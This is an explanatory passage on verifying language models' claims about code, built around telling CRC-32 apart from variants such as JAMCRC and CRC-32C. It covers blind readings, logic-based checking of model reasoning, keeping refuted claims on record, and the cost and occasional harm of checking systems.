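Finding the polynomial constant 0xEDB88320 isn't enough to identify CRC-32. A variant called JAMCRC has the same polynomial and starting value but leaves out the final inversion, and its result for "123456789" is 0x340BC6D9. A reader who checked only the constant would mistake JAMCRC for CRC-32. Checking the test output as well is more convincing, because the two checks would miss different mistakes.

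Yin makes a more general point with a maths problem that asked for every value of *a* that gives a certain function a maximum of 3. The model proposed *a* = 2. The checker substituted 2, found that it worked and passed the answer, but *a* = 0 was also a solution. Substitution can confirm a proposed answer, but it can't show whether others are missing. Many claims about code also cover every case. For example, "No negative number reaches line 13" is a claim about every possible input, so testing only some inputs can refute it but can't prove it.

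For such claims, a program can sometimes check the reasoning itself. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had a model turn its explanations into logical statements for a conventional program to examine. An explanation is sound if two implications hold:

- code ⇒ model's claims
- model's claims ⇒ conclusion

The researchers checked only whether the claims supported the conclusion. Their method validated the model's reasoning for 13 of 20 errors involving uninitialized variables. It also caught 6 of the model's 8 wrong judgements on 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent.

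Failing to check a model's claims against the code is a serious gap where labels are concerned, because a model can reason validly from a false label to a wrong conclusion. In one of the researchers' examples, two snippets differed in that one called `has_value()` and the other called `IsEmpty()`. The model assumed from the names that the functions were exact opposites and wrongly declared the snippets equivalent. It still reasoned wrongly after the researchers supplied the definitions of both functions. The models were Gemini versions from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better on this example.

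### Keep the refuted claims on record

After the tests, the analyst's list might look like this:

| Claim | Origin | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes CRC-32 | Model's guess, copied twice | "123456789" gives 0xCBF43926 | Refuted, gave 0xE3069283 |
| Computes CRC-32C | Blind pass | "123456789" gives 0xE3069283, and 32 zero bytes give 0x8A9136AA | Passed both |
| Protects against tampering | Colleague's comment | Altered data with a new CRC fails the check | Refuted, it passed |
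| The device checks every message | Last month's report | Needs the rest of the program | Open |

Liu and Gao got better results when the model saw the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code, rather than deleted. A record of the refutation also shows the next reader or model why the name changed. Without it, someone who finds the old report may change the name back.

The analyst should then look for work that relied on the false claim. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, keeps a ledger of its steps and their dependencies. Separate models review the entries and can recompute results with their own tools. If they reject an entry, it stays in the ledger marked as rejected, and the main model has to add a correction and redo everything that depended on the entry. In the analyst's file, a function that calls `crc32` may have been named `make_zip_packet`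 because of the name `crc32`, and correcting the `crc32` label won't change the caller's name.

### What the checks cost

Checking takes more model calls. Liu and Gao's separate check doubled the number of calls, and a blind pass adds more. Blind readings can be reused to check different labels because they don't depend on the label. Sabbaghan and Caragea needed 5,206 blind readings to check the labels from all three models. With the labels visible, they would have needed 6,544, even reusing a reading whenever two models gave the same label.

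Hiding the supplied claims also hides the true ones, which are often useful. The analyst should therefore treat the blind result as a first reading and compare it with the labels before reaching a conclusion. Asking a model to write a new program removed most wrong names in Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, but it discards even more of the supplied information and leaves the analyst with a second program to compare with the original.

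A checking system can also make a model's answers worse. Yin's system for maths problems divided each problem into parts, solved them, checked them and combined the results. Over three runs it solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems, while the same model without the system solved all 20 every time. The problems were too easy to show any benefit from checking. Yin attributes the losses mainly to the way the model divided up the problems. An analyst would do better to check claims separately than to make the model answer everything through a long chain of checks.

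Testing a claim may take a minute if it means running one function on nine characters, or days if it means showing that every caller checks a length. It makes sense to start with claims that are quick to test and those that would do serious damage if false. A wrong name for a checksum, for example, matters a great deal to an analyst who has to produce valid messages, but may not matter if she only wants to know roughly what each part of a program does.

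Some claims can't be tested from the code, such as what a server expects, what the author intended, or whether somebody tried the device with real hardware. The analyst can ask for the server's specification or the log of the hardware test. Until she has it, the claim stays open, and any conclusion that depends on it should state it as a condition. A model that helps her also needs to know which claims are open, so she should mark them on the list she gives it.
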